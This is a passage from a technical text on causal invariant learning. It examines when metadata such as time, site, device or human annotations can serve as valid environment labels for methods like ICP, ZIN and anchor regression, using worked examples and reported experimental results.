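with standard normal noise $N$ and $M_Y$. The causal slope is 1, and its squared error at a hospital with $A=t$ is $1+t^2$. As $\gamma$ grows, anchor regression approaches a slope of 2, which is not the causal effect but has an error of 2 at every hospital of this kind. The protection is limited to hospitals where severity and reporting rules change together in the same proportion. If severity alone rises by $t$ at a hospital with $A=0$, the slope of 2 has an error of $2+t^2$ and the causal slope an error of 1.

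A hospital with its own reporting rules can be a useful anchor even though it fails as an environment label for ICP or ZIN. An anchor must be exogenous, so the theorem doesn't cover a ward that staff assign after reading the report.

On finite data, anchor regression coincides with a family of estimators called K-class, which econometricians have studied since the 1950s to improve on two-stage least squares. Rothenhäusler and colleagues credit Martin Emil Jakobsen with noticing this. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, proves that K-class estimators in general are robust to limited interventions on exogenous variables. He also proposes a rule that uses the data to choose how far to move from two-stage least squares towards ordinary regression. In simulations with weak instruments, the resulting estimator had a smaller squared error than competing estimators.

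Squared error suits a numerical label such as earnings better than a yes-or-no label such as the mention of pneumonia. In *Distributional Anchor Regression*, Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021) therefore replace it with the likelihood of the observed labels, which also allows for ordered categories and for values known only to lie in some range. The penalty then applies to a more general residual, which for a binary label and a logistic model is the label minus its predicted probability. A large penalty thus pushes the model to match the share of positive reports at each hospital. Even with the largest possible penalty, the model generally isn't causal, because the anchor may act on the label directly.

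## What data can and cannot show about validity

Economists defend an instrument mostly by argument, because it must be independent of variables they can't observe. The preservation condition for an environment label, $Y \perp Z \mid X_v$, involves only observed variables (the label $Y$, the side variable $Z$ and some of the inputs, $X_v$), but we can't test it directly because we don't know in advance which inputs make up $X_v$. Finding them is the purpose of invariant learning, which assumes that $Z$ is valid. We can test whether $Y \perp Z \mid X_S$ for any set of inputs $X_S$ we choose, but the result shows whether $Z$ is valid only if $X_S$ is $X_v$.

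### A stable feature that isn't a cause

In the earlier example, two equal-sized sites have different label mechanisms. The label matches its direct cause $X_1$, a fair coin, 90% of the time at site A and 60% at site B. In this version, $X_2$, an effect of the label, matches the label 85% of the time at both sites. Half of the labels are positive at each site.

| Features | Loss, shared classifier | Penalty when split by site | ICP, given enough data |
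|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0 | Accepts |
| $X_1$, the direct cause | 0.811 | 0.091 | Rejects |
| $X_2$, the effect | 0.610 | 0 | Accepts |
| Both | 0.511 | 0.055 | Rejects |

ZIN uses both features when $\lambda$ is below about 1.8 and only $X_2$ above that. ICP returns no features because the two sets it accepts have none in common.

Both results depend on a coincidence. From site A to site B, the share of positive labels falls from 90% to 60% among patients with $X_1=1$ and rises from 10% to 40% among the others. Since each group contains half of the patients, the changes cancel, and the label is equally common at both sites. This also makes $X_2$ look stable, because by Bayes' rule the probability of the label given $X_2$ depends on the site only through the label's frequency. In the graph, an arrow runs from site to label, and conditioning on inputs can't block it. The two independences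 in the data, $Y \perp Z$ and $Y \perp Z \mid X_2$, therefore don't follow from d-separation, and the distribution is not faithful to the graph.

Assuming faithfulness leads to the wrong answer here. A different history gives every combination of site, inputs and label exactly the same probability. In this second history, $X_2$ is the fair coin, the label copies it with probability 0.85 at both sites, and $X_1$ is an effect that copies the label with probability 0.9 at A and 0.6 at B. No effects cancel, the site is a valid environment label, and $X_2$ is the right feature to use. No test on these data can tell the two histories apart, and assuming faithfulness always selects the second. If the first is true, a model that relies on $X_2$ can fail badly at a new site.

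An approximate cancellation can also mislead. If $X_1=1$ for 60% of the patients at both sites, 58% of labels are positive at A and 52% at B. Among patients with $X_2=1$, 88.7% of labels are positive at A and 86.0% at B. A standard test at the 5% level needs roughly 1,100 patients per site for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the label's frequency, and roughly 2,100 for the same chance of detecting the difference in its relation to $X_2$. With 1,500 per site, ICP can reject the empty set, accept $X_2$ and report it as a cause of the label, although it is an effect.

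Comparing the label's frequencies across the values of $Z$ is a useful first step. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* notes that a representation that ignores the inputs is invariant exactly when these frequencies match. When they match, ICP returns the empty set regardless of which other predictor sets pass its test, so, as Peters and colleagues point out, the search can stop at once.

### Two tests, step by step

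Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare six kinds of test for $Y \perp Z \mid X_S$. The one that did consistently well in their simulations compares residuals:

1. Pool the data from all environments and fit a flexible model that predicts $Y$ from $X_S$.
2. Subtract the predictions from the labels to get the residuals.
3. For each environment, test whether its residuals have the same distribution as those of all the other environments together. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. Alternatively, the Wilcoxon test compares typical values and Levene's test compares spread.
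4. Multiply the smallest p-value by the number of tests, and reject $X_S$ if the result is below the chosen level.

Comparing only the average residuals is not enough. In the two-site example, a pooled model with $X_1$ predicts probabilities of 75% and 25%. At site A, its average residual is $+0.15$ for patients with $X_1=1$ and $-0.15$ for the rest. At site B, the signs are reversed. The overall average is zero at both sites, so a test of averages, which Peters and colleagues suggest for logistic regression, would miss the difference between sites. The mean squared residual does differ, at 0.11 for A and 0.26 for B.

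Even comparing the full distribution of residuals across environments can miss a change in how the label depends on $X$. In a variant of an example from Heinze-Deml and colleagues, the label is $2X$ plus noise in one environment and $-X$ plus the same noise in the other, with $X$ standard normal in both. The pooled slope is 0.5, so the residuals are $1.5X$ plus noise and $-1.5X$ plus noise, which have the same distribution. Checking whether the residuals are correlated with $X$ within each environment would reveal the change.

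The second test reverses the prediction:

1. Split the data into a training part and a test part, for example two thirds and one third.
2. Train a model to predict $Z$ from $X_S$ and $Y$.
3. Train another to predict $Z$ from $X_S$ and a randomly shuffled copy of $Y$, so that both have the same number of inputs.
4. Reject $X_S$ if the first model is significantly more accurate on the test part.

If $Y \perp Z \mid X_S$, the real label gives no help in guessing the environment. In the example, $X_1$ alone predicts the site with 50% accuracy, and $X_1$ with the label reaches 65%, so the test rejects $X_1$. With $X_2$, accuracy is 50% either way. But accuracy is a crude measure when one environment dominates. If site A supplied 90% of the patients, the best guess would be A for everyone, with or without the label, and the test would accept $X_1$. Log loss avoids this problem. The improvement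 in log loss equals

$$H(Z \mid X_S) - H(Z \mid X_S, Y) = H(Y \mid X_S) - H(Y \mid X_S, Z),$$

and the right side is ZIN's penalty when the groups are the values of $Z$.

### What rejection and acceptance mean

If every set of inputs fails, there are several possible explanations:

- $Z$ is invalid.
- The inputs leave out a cause of the label that differs between environments.
- The test uses the wrong kind of model.
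- The test has rejected the true causes by mistake.

Data on the recorded variables can't show whether hospitals differ in how many patients have an earlier image or in their reporting rules.

A wrong model can do more than cause rejections. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give an example where $Z$ shifts only $X_1$, and

$$Y = X_1 + \tfrac12 X_1^2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = X_1^2 + \varepsilon_Y + \varepsilon_2,$$

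with normal noise terms of equal variance. Here $Z$ is valid and $X_1$ is the only cause. A straight line can't describe the curve, so linear ICP rejects $X_1$. But $Y - X_1 - \tfrac12 X_2 = \tfrac12(\varepsilon_Y - \varepsilon_2)$, which has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of both inputs. With unlimited data, linear ICP accepts only the pair and reports $X_2$, an effect of the label, as a cause. The coefficients must match closely for this to happen, but nothing in the output would warn the analyst.

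Peters and colleagues searched for causes of gene activity in yeast, using data from 160 unmodified samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. To guard against poor models, they made no prediction for a gene unless at least one set of inputs had a p-value above 0.1, a cutoff far higher than their threshold for rejecting a set. This rule discards cases where every set fits badly and a few barely pass. It does not help in the two-site example, where $X_2$ fits perfectly.

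Acceptance is even weaker evidence. If $Z$ is a column of random numbers, every feature set is stable. A test with too little data also accepts many sets. In simulations with four true causes, Patel's test examined 210 four-feature sets and accepted an average of 25 with 500 samples and 4 with 2,000.

Methods that give each set a probability don't remove the ambiguity. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* addresses ICP's habit of returning nothing by computing

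$$p(S \mid \text{data}) \propto p(S) \prod_{e} \prod_{i} \frac{g(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei}^S)}{p_e(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei}^S)},$$

where $g$ is the label's distribution fitted to the pooled data and $p_e$ is the one fitted to environment $e$. For a stable set the two agree and the ratio is close to 1. In the two-site example the probability of $X_1$ would shrink towards zero as data accumulate, and the prior would largely decide between $X_2$ and the empty set. The model assumes that an invariant set exists, and its consistency result also requires that set to be unique. Its probabilities express uncertainty about the features, given that the environments are valid.

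### How often the tests are wrong

With a few yes-or-no features, one can compare the label's frequency between sites for every combination of feature values. This is much harder with continuous features, because hardly any two patients have the same values. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no test works in general. If a test falsely rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution where conditional independence holds, it also rejects at most 5% of the time under any distribution where it doesn't hold.

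Suppose the tenth decimal digit of a lung cloudiness measurement encodes the hospital. Anyone who knew the measurement exactly would know the hospital, so the label would be independent of the hospital given the measurement. But no realistic sample could distinguish this from data where the hospital affects the label directly. A test that rarely rejects independence in the first case will therefore rarely reject it in the second. Practical tests have to assume that the label depends on the features reasonably smoothly.

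Shah and Peters propose one such test, the generalised covariance measure. It predicts $Y$ and $Z$ from $X_S$ and checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. Its false rejection rate is close to the chosen level if both predictions are accurate enough, and one can often judge whether they are.

That requirement fails when the environments barely overlap. If one hospital sees only severe cases and another only mild ones, the data contain no patients with the same signs at both. The stability of the label mechanism is then an extrapolation. Patel's simulations show what happens to tests in such conditions. They had ten inputs, five environments with strongly shifted inputs, and 2,000 samples. The label mechanism was the same everywhere, so any rejection of the true causes was an error. The nominal rate was 5%:

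| Test | False rejections, linear mechanism | Nonlinear, unbounded | Nonlinear, saturating | Detects an effect added to the causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare residuals among examples with similar predictions | 49.3% | 50.0% | 24.0% | 81% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 100% | 100% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Flexible model, compare all residuals | 6.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 86% |
| Flexible model, compare residuals among examples with similar inputs | 6.7% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 28% |

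The first test fails because two examples can have the same prediction but very different inputs, so the model's errors still differ between environments. The generalised covariance measure fails because the inputs nearly determine the environment, which makes the prediction of $Z$ unreliable. Its 100% detection rate is meaningless because it rejects everything. Patel chose the last test, which shuffles the environment labels within groups of similar examples. With 150 repetitions per setting, only its 8.7% rate is clearly hard to attribute to chance, but the test misses most added effects. Strong differences between environments help with exposure but make testing harder, and no choice of statistic can make up for missing overlap.

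Heinze-Deml and colleagues counted an error only when ICP named a false cause. By this count, they report error rates close to or below 5% for all six of their kinds of test, which seem to conflict with Patel's figures. If a test wrongly rejects the true causes and everything else as well, ICP returns nothing, which doesn't count as an error. Someone who reads the same rejection as evidence against $Z$ does make an error, so a test that is safe for ICP may be unsafe for judging a side variable. More data can make this worse. For one target in their simulations, raising the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 reduced power, which they attribute to small errors in the fitted model becoming statistically significant.

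Before running the test, one can partly check whether it is reliable with these environments by keeping the real inputs and the real $Z$, simulating labels from a model that uses only $X_S$, and counting how often the test rejects. A rate far above 5% means that the test is unreliable here. A rate near 5% is less conclusive, because the real label mechanism may differ from the simulated one.

### Diagnostics based on mutual information

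In October 2026, *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* proposed quicker checks that involve no search over sets of inputs. The first computes the mutual information between the environment and each input, and requires the largest value to be at least 0.05 nats (0.072 bits). Below that, its argument goes, an invariance penalty has nothing to act on. The second is the difference $I(E;Y) - I(E;\hat Y)$ from the ward example, where $\hat Y$ is an ordinary model's prediction. A value near zero is supposed to mean that the inputs account for the association between environment and label. The results for four industrial datasets, in nats, were:

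| Dataset | Environments | Largest $I(E;X_j)$ | $I(E;Y)$ | $I(E;Y) - I(E;\hat Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scania trucks | Clusters of a preliminary classifier's residuals | 0.396 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| C-MAPSS engines | Recorded operating condition | 0.501 | 0.007 | −0.000 |
| Gas sensor | Recorded batch | 0.591 | 0.132 | −0.003 |
| MetroPT-3 | Clusters of the inputs | 0.626 | 0.469 | −0.161 |

The paper concludes that all four sets of environments are identifiable from the inputs and that none provides a shortcut to the label.

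The first check measures whether the inputs differ between environments, but exposure requires a change in how the inputs relate to the label. In the original binary example, a spurious feature matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, but each input takes each of its two values half the time in both. The mutual information between the environment and either input is therefore zero, yet ZIN can use these environments to find the invariant feature. The ward, a consequence of the label, passes the check because it shares 0.091 nats of mutual information with the spurious feature.

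In the two-site example, the second check accepts site as an environment label even though it is invalid. The label is equally common at A and B, so $I(E;Y)=0$. An ordinary model follows $X_2$, which is also equally common at both, so $I(E;\hat Y)=0$. The difference between the two quantities is zero even though the label mechanism changes from 90% to 60% agreement. The small differences for Scania and C-MAPSS are also nearly uninformative, because $I(E;Y)$ was close to zero.

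The Scania groups need particular caution because they are formed from a classifier's residuals, which depend on the label. They can therefore resemble the indicator $B$, which recorded whether a digit's shape agreed with its label. Splitting on $B$ was harmful even though $B$ was independent of the label. The MetroPT-3 groups are a function of the inputs, so the label is independent of them given all the inputs, but not necessarily given $X_v$. If some inputs are effects of the label, the groups are descendants of the label.

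The second check also tests the wrong condition. The paper takes a near-zero difference as support for $P(Y \mid X, E) \approx P(Y \mid X)$, where $X$ contains all the inputs. If that were exactly true, the full set of inputs would be stable, and ZIN would have no reason to drop any of them. Useful environments should violate it, because the inputs include spurious features. We need to know $I(E;Y \mid X_v)$ instead. We can estimate $I(E;Y \mid X_S)$ for each candidate set, but in the two-site example this gives 0.091 bits for $X_1$ and zero for $X_2$, the same figures that misled ZIN.

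### Comparing several candidate variables

If two side variables are both valid, the true causes must be stable under each of them. Comparing two variables can therefore show that at least one is invalid, even when neither can be ruled out alone. Suppose the two-site data also record the period of each scan. The label matches $X_1$ 75% of the time in both periods, and matches $X_2$ 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second, with positive labels equally common throughout. $X_2$ is stable across sites and $X_1$ is stable across periods, but no non-empty set of inputs is stable across both. If the inputs include all the causes of the label, at least one of the variables must be invalid. The site is invalid if $X_1$ is the cause, and the period is invalid if $X_2$ is.

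A majority vote among more variables helps only if the variables would fail for different reasons. Hospital, district and scanner serial number often divide the patients in nearly the same way, so one hospital's unusual reporting rules would make $X_1$ look unstable under all three. Agreement between hospital and day of the week would be more persuasive. In the fertility study, Heinze-Deml and colleagues mention time as an alternative to continent. Child mortality would be a more convincing cause if it passed the test under both splits, because lasting cultural differences between continents and worldwide changes over time are different threats to validity.

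Trying several variables also increases the risk of a chance result. Peters and colleagues suggest combining the results of different groupings after adjusting the test level. With three variables and an overall error rate of 5%, each analysis would run at about 1.7%, and every cause found in any of them would count. The 5% error rate is guaranteed only if all three variables are valid. Picking the variable that gives the most plausible features doesn't guarantee that rate, and it treats the analyst's expectations as evidence.

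When people assign the labels, a small experiment can test the label mechanism without identifying $X_v$. Suppose two radiologists at each site independently read the same set of images without seeing any earlier report. The visible causes of the label are then the same for all four readers, whatever those causes are. If the label follows $X_1$ as in the first history, the two readers at A will agree on 82% of the images and the two at B on 52%. If it follows $X_2$ as in the second, both pairs will agree on about 75%. A few dozen images would usually be enough to tell these cases apart, but adding patients to the original dataset would not, no matter how many were added.

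## Applying the conditions to time, place, device and annotations

Because data can rarely establish that a side variable is valid, choosing one depends mostly on knowing how the column came about. For any candidate, one can ask:

- Can it change how the label arises from its direct causes?
- Can the label influence it?
- Does it share a hidden cause with the label?
- Does it change how the spurious features relate to the label?

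A good environment variable gets three noes and then a yes. These are the typical answers for common kinds of metadata:

| Metadata | Changes the label mechanism | Influenced by the label | Hidden cause shared with the label | Changes spurious relations | Disqualifying fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Often, over long periods | No, if fixed before the label | No, but unmeasured causes drift with it | Usually | The definition of the label changed during the period |
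| Place or site | Often, through local rules | Sometimes, if a diagnosis leads to a transfer | Often, through referral | Usually | Sites label identical cases differently |
| Device | Only if it helps to produce the label | If staff choose it after the diagnosis | If staff choose it by severity | Sometimes | Staff choose the device using information the model lacks |
| Annotation of the input | Rarely | Often | Often, through the annotator's impression | Sometimes | The annotator could see the label or its effects |

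### Time

A date that precedes the label can't be an effect of it. It is harder to know whether the label mechanism stayed the same, since definitions, habits and unmeasured causes all drift. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classify drift by the part of the causal graph that changes:

| Kind of drift | What changes | Is $P(Y \mid X_v)$ stable? |
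|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | The distribution of an observed variable that has no causes in the graph | Yes |
| Endogenous | How an input depends on its causes | Yes |
| Target | How the label depends on its direct causes | No |
| Confounder | The distribution of a common cause of an input and the label | Only if the common cause is itself an input |
| Structural | Which variables cause which | Usually not, if the label gains or loses a cause |

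One of their examples of a changing mechanism is a patient who becomes resistant to a drug, so that the same dose has less effect. For structural drift, they describe a new tax that begins to affect demand for a product. If the tax rate is on record, a single mechanism can describe both periods by taking the rate as an input, set to zero for the earlier period.

Confounder drift is harder to notice. In their medical example, severe illness makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely. Suppose the treatment has no effect, 90% of mild and 40% of severe cases recover, and doctors treat 20% of mild and 80% of severe cases. If the share of severe cases rises from 20% to 60%, recovery among treated patients drops from 65% to 47%. In a model given the treatment but not the severity, the relation between treatment and recovery would be unstable, although neither the drug nor the disease has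 changed.

Time is therefore safest as an environment label within a period when the labelling rules stayed the same. For stock prices, Mey and Castro instead suggest separating environments at the dates of important financial laws, which they expect to change both the causes of price movements and the strength of their effects. Their method allows coefficients to differ between environments, but ICP and ZIN would tend to reject the true causes when the coefficients differ.

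The year of a school photograph comes closer to the ideal. In a 2023 study of continuous environments, Lin and colleagues trained a model to classify gender in American yearbook photographs from 1930 to 1970 and tested it on photographs from 1970 to 2013. Hairstyles and clothes changed a great deal in that time, but schools probably recorded gender in much the same way throughout. In the worst test period, their method was 71.2% accurate, about 13 percentage points higher than ordinary training.

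The time of day is a more doubtful choice. In the same work, the task was to predict whether processor use on Alipay's servers would exceed 13%, based on ten inputs such as network traffic. The test data came from between 10:00 and 15:00, and the training data came from other hours. Accuracy was 57.4% for ordinary training, 66.5% for IRM with one environment per hour, and 71.3% for their method with the exact minute. But if requests at midday take more computation than the same volume of traffic at night, time of day is a proxy for an unmeasured cause of the load. The higher accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the benefit of exposing spurious features can outweigh the harm from a small change in the label mechanism.

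Changes over time in the mix of cases are usually harmless and can be useful. *TIF* (2025), which looks for features of Android malware that remain informative over time, shows that the shares of the ten largest malware families vary between periods. This variation doesn't change the label mechanism if the families differ only in the model's input features. The mechanism does change if security companies start counting aggressive advertising software as malware.

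Some studies derive environments from earlier measurements instead of timestamps. *RiskTraf* (2026) forecasts traffic flow and groups the data by past speed and road occupancy. Later flow can't influence these measurements, but congestion limits flow directly, and an accident can lower both the speed now and the flow later. The split is therefore safe only if the model's inputs capture these influences. The method also penalizes differences in loss between groups, as REx does. If congested traffic is inherently harder to predict, a model that relies only on the true causes will be penalized too.

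### House prices and the year of construction

Lin and colleagues tested ZIN in 2022 on house prices, with the year of construction as $Z$. They trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested on houses built between 1950 and 2000. The label was the price, normalised among houses from the same year. The mean squared errors were:

| Method | Training | Test, average | Test, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
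| Ordinary training | 0.114 | 0.476 | 0.670 |
| IRM, one environment per decade | 0.133 | 0.446 | 0.682 |
| EIIL | 0.684 | 0.963 | 1.391 |
| ZIN | 0.228 | 0.334 | 0.482 |

ZIN has the lowest test error by a wide margin, but the year of construction is a questionable environment variable. A buyer may pay more for a newer house with the same number of rooms, so the year is plausibly a direct cause of the price. Normalising prices within each year is meant to remove this effect, but we saw earlier that it goes wrong when houses from some years are larger than those from other years.

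Suppose a house's price, in thousands of dollars, equals its size in square metres, plus a premium of 30 if it dates from 1940 rather than 1910. Houses from 1910 average 100 in both size and price, while houses from 1940 average 130 in size and 160 in price. A house of 120 square metres costs 120 if it is from 1910 and 150 if it is from 1940. Subtracting each year's average price changes these prices to $+20$ and $-10$. This removes the premium, but a house from 1940 now has a normalised price 30 lower than a house of the same size from 1910. If the average sizes had been equal, the subtraction would have removed exactly the direct effect of the year.

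Subtraction also doesn't remove differences in slope. If buyers pay 1,000 dollars per square metre for older houses and 1,500 for newer ones, the normalised price still rises faster with size for the newer houses. Dividing by the standard deviation within each year would remove this difference only if size varied equally in both years and nothing else affected the price.

Lin and colleagues (2023) turned the same data into a classification task, predicting whether a house costs more than the average for its year. The 120-square-metre house would count as expensive in 1910 but not in 1940. Their method reached 79.3% test accuracy, compared with 73.9% for ordinary training.

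The year of construction is also one of the 17 inputs, so the model can learn to correct for yearly averages within the training period, though it has to extrapolate the correction to houses built after 1950. As with the patient's age, giving a flexible model $Z$ as an input removes ZIN's penalty on spurious features, so ZIN's theorem doesn't explain the result on house prices. The penalty may have acted as general regularisation, since it doubled the training error and could have kept a small network from fitting details of the older houses. Repeating the experiment with randomly shuffled years as $Z$ would help show whether the year itself mattered.

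### Place and land cover

Place combines several kinds of difference. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* mentions patient demographics and clinical workflows as sources of differences between hospitals. In the X-ray example, differences in patients were harmless as long as the signs accounted for them, but differences in reporting rules were harmful. Countries and continents may differ in even more influences, as the fertility example showed.

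Lin and colleagues' 2022 experiment on land cover compares two side variables that both describe a place. The model receives a series of satellite measurements and predicts one of six types of land cover, such as grassland. It was trained on locations outside Africa and tested both there and in Africa:

| Method | Accuracy outside Africa | Accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 58.3% |
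| Ordinary training with climate as an extra input | 76.6% | 54.8% |
| EIIL | 72.6% | 64.8% |
| ZIN, climate as $Z$ | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| ZIN, latitude and longitude as $Z$ | 72.2% | 66.1% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result with climate to the information climate contains about the label. The second row partly supports this explanation. Adding climate to the inputs helped slightly outside Africa, so climate seems to contain some information about land cover that the satellite measurements don't. But adding it hurt performance in Africa.

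However, this can't fully explain the difference between climate and location. The climate variables were averages over time, and a place's average climate depends almost entirely on where it is, so nearly every split by climate can also be made by latitude and longitude. Since the preservation condition must hold for every split, location should violate it if climate does. Location may have done better because it also allows splits that expose more spurious features, or because ZIN's small grouping network can't easily reconstruct the climate from coordinates.

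Location may fail the condition for a second reason. If the label is the actual vegetation on the ground, the light that reaches the satellite is an effect of the label, not a cause. Suppose a pattern of light appears over 60% of savanna and 20% of cropland. In a region with equal amounts of both, a place with this pattern is savanna with probability $0.3/(0.3+0.1) = 75\%$. In a region with 20% savanna and 80% cropland, the probability is $0.12/(0.12+0.16) = 43\%$. The probability of the label given the pattern therefore depends on how common each type of land is, even though the pattern has a stable physical origin.

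EIIL, which used no metadata, came within 1.3 points of ZIN with location. Lin and colleagues suspect that EIIL's reference model happened to learn the spurious features here. The test data also cover only one continent. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) reran ZIN on land cover and reported out-of-distribution accuracy of 62.3% (± 2.7 points), compared with 58.4% for ordinary training. ZIN's advantage over ordinary training therefore seems real but modest, and the ranking of location and climate is uncertain.

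### Referral between hospitals

Bai, Su and Nie (2026), in *CIV-DG*, point out that complex cases tend to go to large specialist hospitals, and that models can then use traces of the hospital in the image as a shortcut to the diagnosis. They treat the hospital as an instrument that is valid only among patients with the same demographics. In their causal model, demographics $D$ influence which hospital $Z$ a patient goes to, and both $D$ and hidden influences $U$ affect the patient's true condition. The image shows that condition along with traces of the hospital. The recorded diagnosis $Y$ depends on the true condition, on $D$ and on $U$, but not on the hospital. The key assumption is that the hospital is independent of the hidden influences given demographics, $Z \perp U \mid D$. If it holds, the diagnostic model's average error should not differ between hospitals among patients with the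 same demographics, and their method penalises such differences.

Bai and colleagues use the language of instruments, but the hospital works more like an environment label here. In this model, the image doesn't cause the diagnosis, so it has no effect to estimate with an instrument. They use "relevance" to mean that the hospital changes the traces in the image, which resembles exposure.

The assumption $Z \perp U \mid D$ is hard to defend with the variables they have. They name unmeasured severity as an example of $U$, and severity is a main reason for referral to a specialist hospital. In their chest X-ray experiment, $D$ consists of age and gender, and two patients of the same age and gender can differ greatly in severity. They also list systematic annotation bias under $U$. Since $Z$ is the public dataset, out of three, that an image comes from, the assumption also fails if the datasets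 derive their diagnoses from reports in different ways.

Their results include an informative control. The first column gives accuracy in the worst group on tissue slides, where $D$ was an artificial variable that the researchers made correlate with the hospital. The second gives the AUC on chest X-rays:

| Method | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.2% | 80.1% |
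| Hospital as $Z$, without conditioning on $D$ | 63.5% | 81.4% |
| Full method with random $Z$ | 66.9% | 82.5% |
| Full method | 70.5% | 84.2% |

The version with random $Z$ achieves about three quarters of the full method's gain on tissue slides and more than half of it on X-rays. Random values can't expose a spurious feature, so much of the gain must come from something else in the method, although Bai and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that it comes from causal guidance. The hospital label accounts for 3.6 points on the slides and 1.7 on the X-rays.

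If hospitals probably differ in how they label cases, anchor regression is a more natural choice because it allows the side variable to affect the label. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applied anchor regression and a nonlinear extension based on decision trees to data from 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases. The improvements were largest for the hospitals that differed most from the training data. The study also found that the best approach for a new hospital changes as it collects its own data. At first it should use only outside data, later it should refit the outside model on local data, and eventually it should train on local data alone.

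### Devices

A device usually doesn't affect what counts as a positive label, and it leaves visible traces in the data. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) estimated that scanner hardware accounts for 13.7% of the variance in raw brain scans, compared with 72.6% for differences between people. The paper's correction for scanner differences reduced the scanner's share to 8.2%.

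The main threat is how staff choose the device. *From Signals to Causes* (2026) warns that scanner type may confound the relation between image features and disease. In the X-ray example, portable scanners are for patients too ill to leave their beds. If radiologists know this and report pneumonia more readily for such patients, the scanner shares a hidden cause with the label. This path doesn't exist if patients go to whichever scanner is free, but missing metadata can reintroduce it. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) notes that clinical datasets often lack reliable or relevant metadata. If staff skip the scanner field in emergencies and an analyst drops every image with that field blank, inclusion depends on severity, which is a form of the selective data collection described earlier.

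A device can also help to produce the label. If the label is a laboratory result and two analysers are calibrated differently, environments defined by analyser have different label mechanisms. With industrial machines, it is often unclear whether a variable affects the label mechanism. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* groups engine data by operating condition and assumes that $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. If one condition wears engines out in ways that the sensors don't register, that condition is a direct cause of failure and the assumption is wrong.

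Even a device that staff assign at random can make real signs look unstable. Suppose half of the patients on each of two scanners have signs of pneumonia, and the label matches the signs 75% of the time. A network correctly identifies whether signs are present in 95% of images from the sharper scanner and 80% from the other. Among images in which it detects signs, 72.5% of labels are positive on the sharper scanner and 65% on the other. This gap comes from image quality alone, whereas Shahin and colleagues' effect arose from differences between patients.

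Splitting by device also has a blind spot that matters for features such as the marker. Suppose 60% of patients on a hospital's portable scanner have pneumonia and 20% on its fixed scanner, and the marker reveals which scanner took the image. A model that uses only the marker predicts 60% and 20%. A separate classifier for each scanner would predict exactly the same, so ZIN's penalty on the marker is zero. In general, if a spurious feature $X_s$ reveals $Z$, then

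$$H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_s)$$

for every split $\rho$, and the exposure condition fails for that feature.

To expose the marker, we need a variable across which the relation between scanner and pneumonia changes. Hospital would work if the data included a second hospital where patients go to whichever scanner is free, because pneumonia would be equally common on both scanners there. Splitting by hospital would then show that the marker's relation to the label is unstable. But this split has the same blind spot for features that reveal the hospital itself. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly from the image, and splitting by hospital would not lead ZIN to drop the features that make this possible. If the network detects the signs of pneumonia imperfectly, those features remain useful for prediction and incur no penalty.

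Randomly assigning patients to devices rules out a hidden common cause of device and label, but it also limits which features a split by device can expose. Disease is then equally common on every device, so a feature that only identifies the device doesn't help predict the label. The split can still expose features whose relationship to the label differs between devices, such as a texture that accompanies disease in 90% of images from one scanner and 70% from another because of their software.

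### Human annotations

People who annotate an input have usually seen all of it, including whatever determines the label. Their annotations can therefore depend on the label itself or on its visible effects, and this is hard to rule out afterwards. Lin and colleagues used annotations as $Z$ in their 2022 experiment with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The label is whether the person is smiling, and the researchers made gender a spurious predictor by building a training set in which most women smile and most men don't. ZIN did not receive gender, but it could use up to seven other annotations: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby.

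| Method | Side variable | Training accuracy | Test, average | Test, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 91.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN | One annotation | 90.6% | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN | Four annotations | 83.6% | 75.2% | 63.5% |
| ZIN | Seven annotations | 83.1% | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| IRM | Gender | 81.3% | 78.4% | 75.0% |

Smiling lifts the cheeks, so "high cheekbones" is plausibly an effect of the label. Bags under the eyes may be one too, because a smile pushes up the lower eyelids. The largest gain in accuracy occurred between one annotation and four. Lin and colleagues don't say which annotations they added at each step, but if they followed the order of their list, high cheekbones was the fourth.

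An annotation that depended only on the smile could not have produced this gain by itself. It would behave like the ward that a hospital chooses after the report. Splitting by ward never made it worthwhile for ZIN to drop a feature, so splitting by such an annotation would not make it worthwhile to drop gender. The annotations must therefore also be related to gender. Blond hair and eyeglasses could be, and annotators may describe women's cheekbones as high more often than men's. Lin and colleagues show that gender and smiling agreed at different rates in the two groups that ZIN formed, so the annotations did expose gender as the spurious feature.

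The test accuracy provides little evidence about whether the annotations also left the label mechanism unchanged, because the test images change only the link between gender and smiling. Still, if splitting by cheekbones had made ZIN discard much of the information about mouths, its average accuracy should have suffered, but it was only about two points below that of IRM with gender. The harm was therefore probably small compared with the benefit. However, ZIN with seven annotations apparently still relied on gender to some extent, since its accuracy in the worst test environment was 15.8 points below its training accuracy, compared with 6.3 points for IRM.

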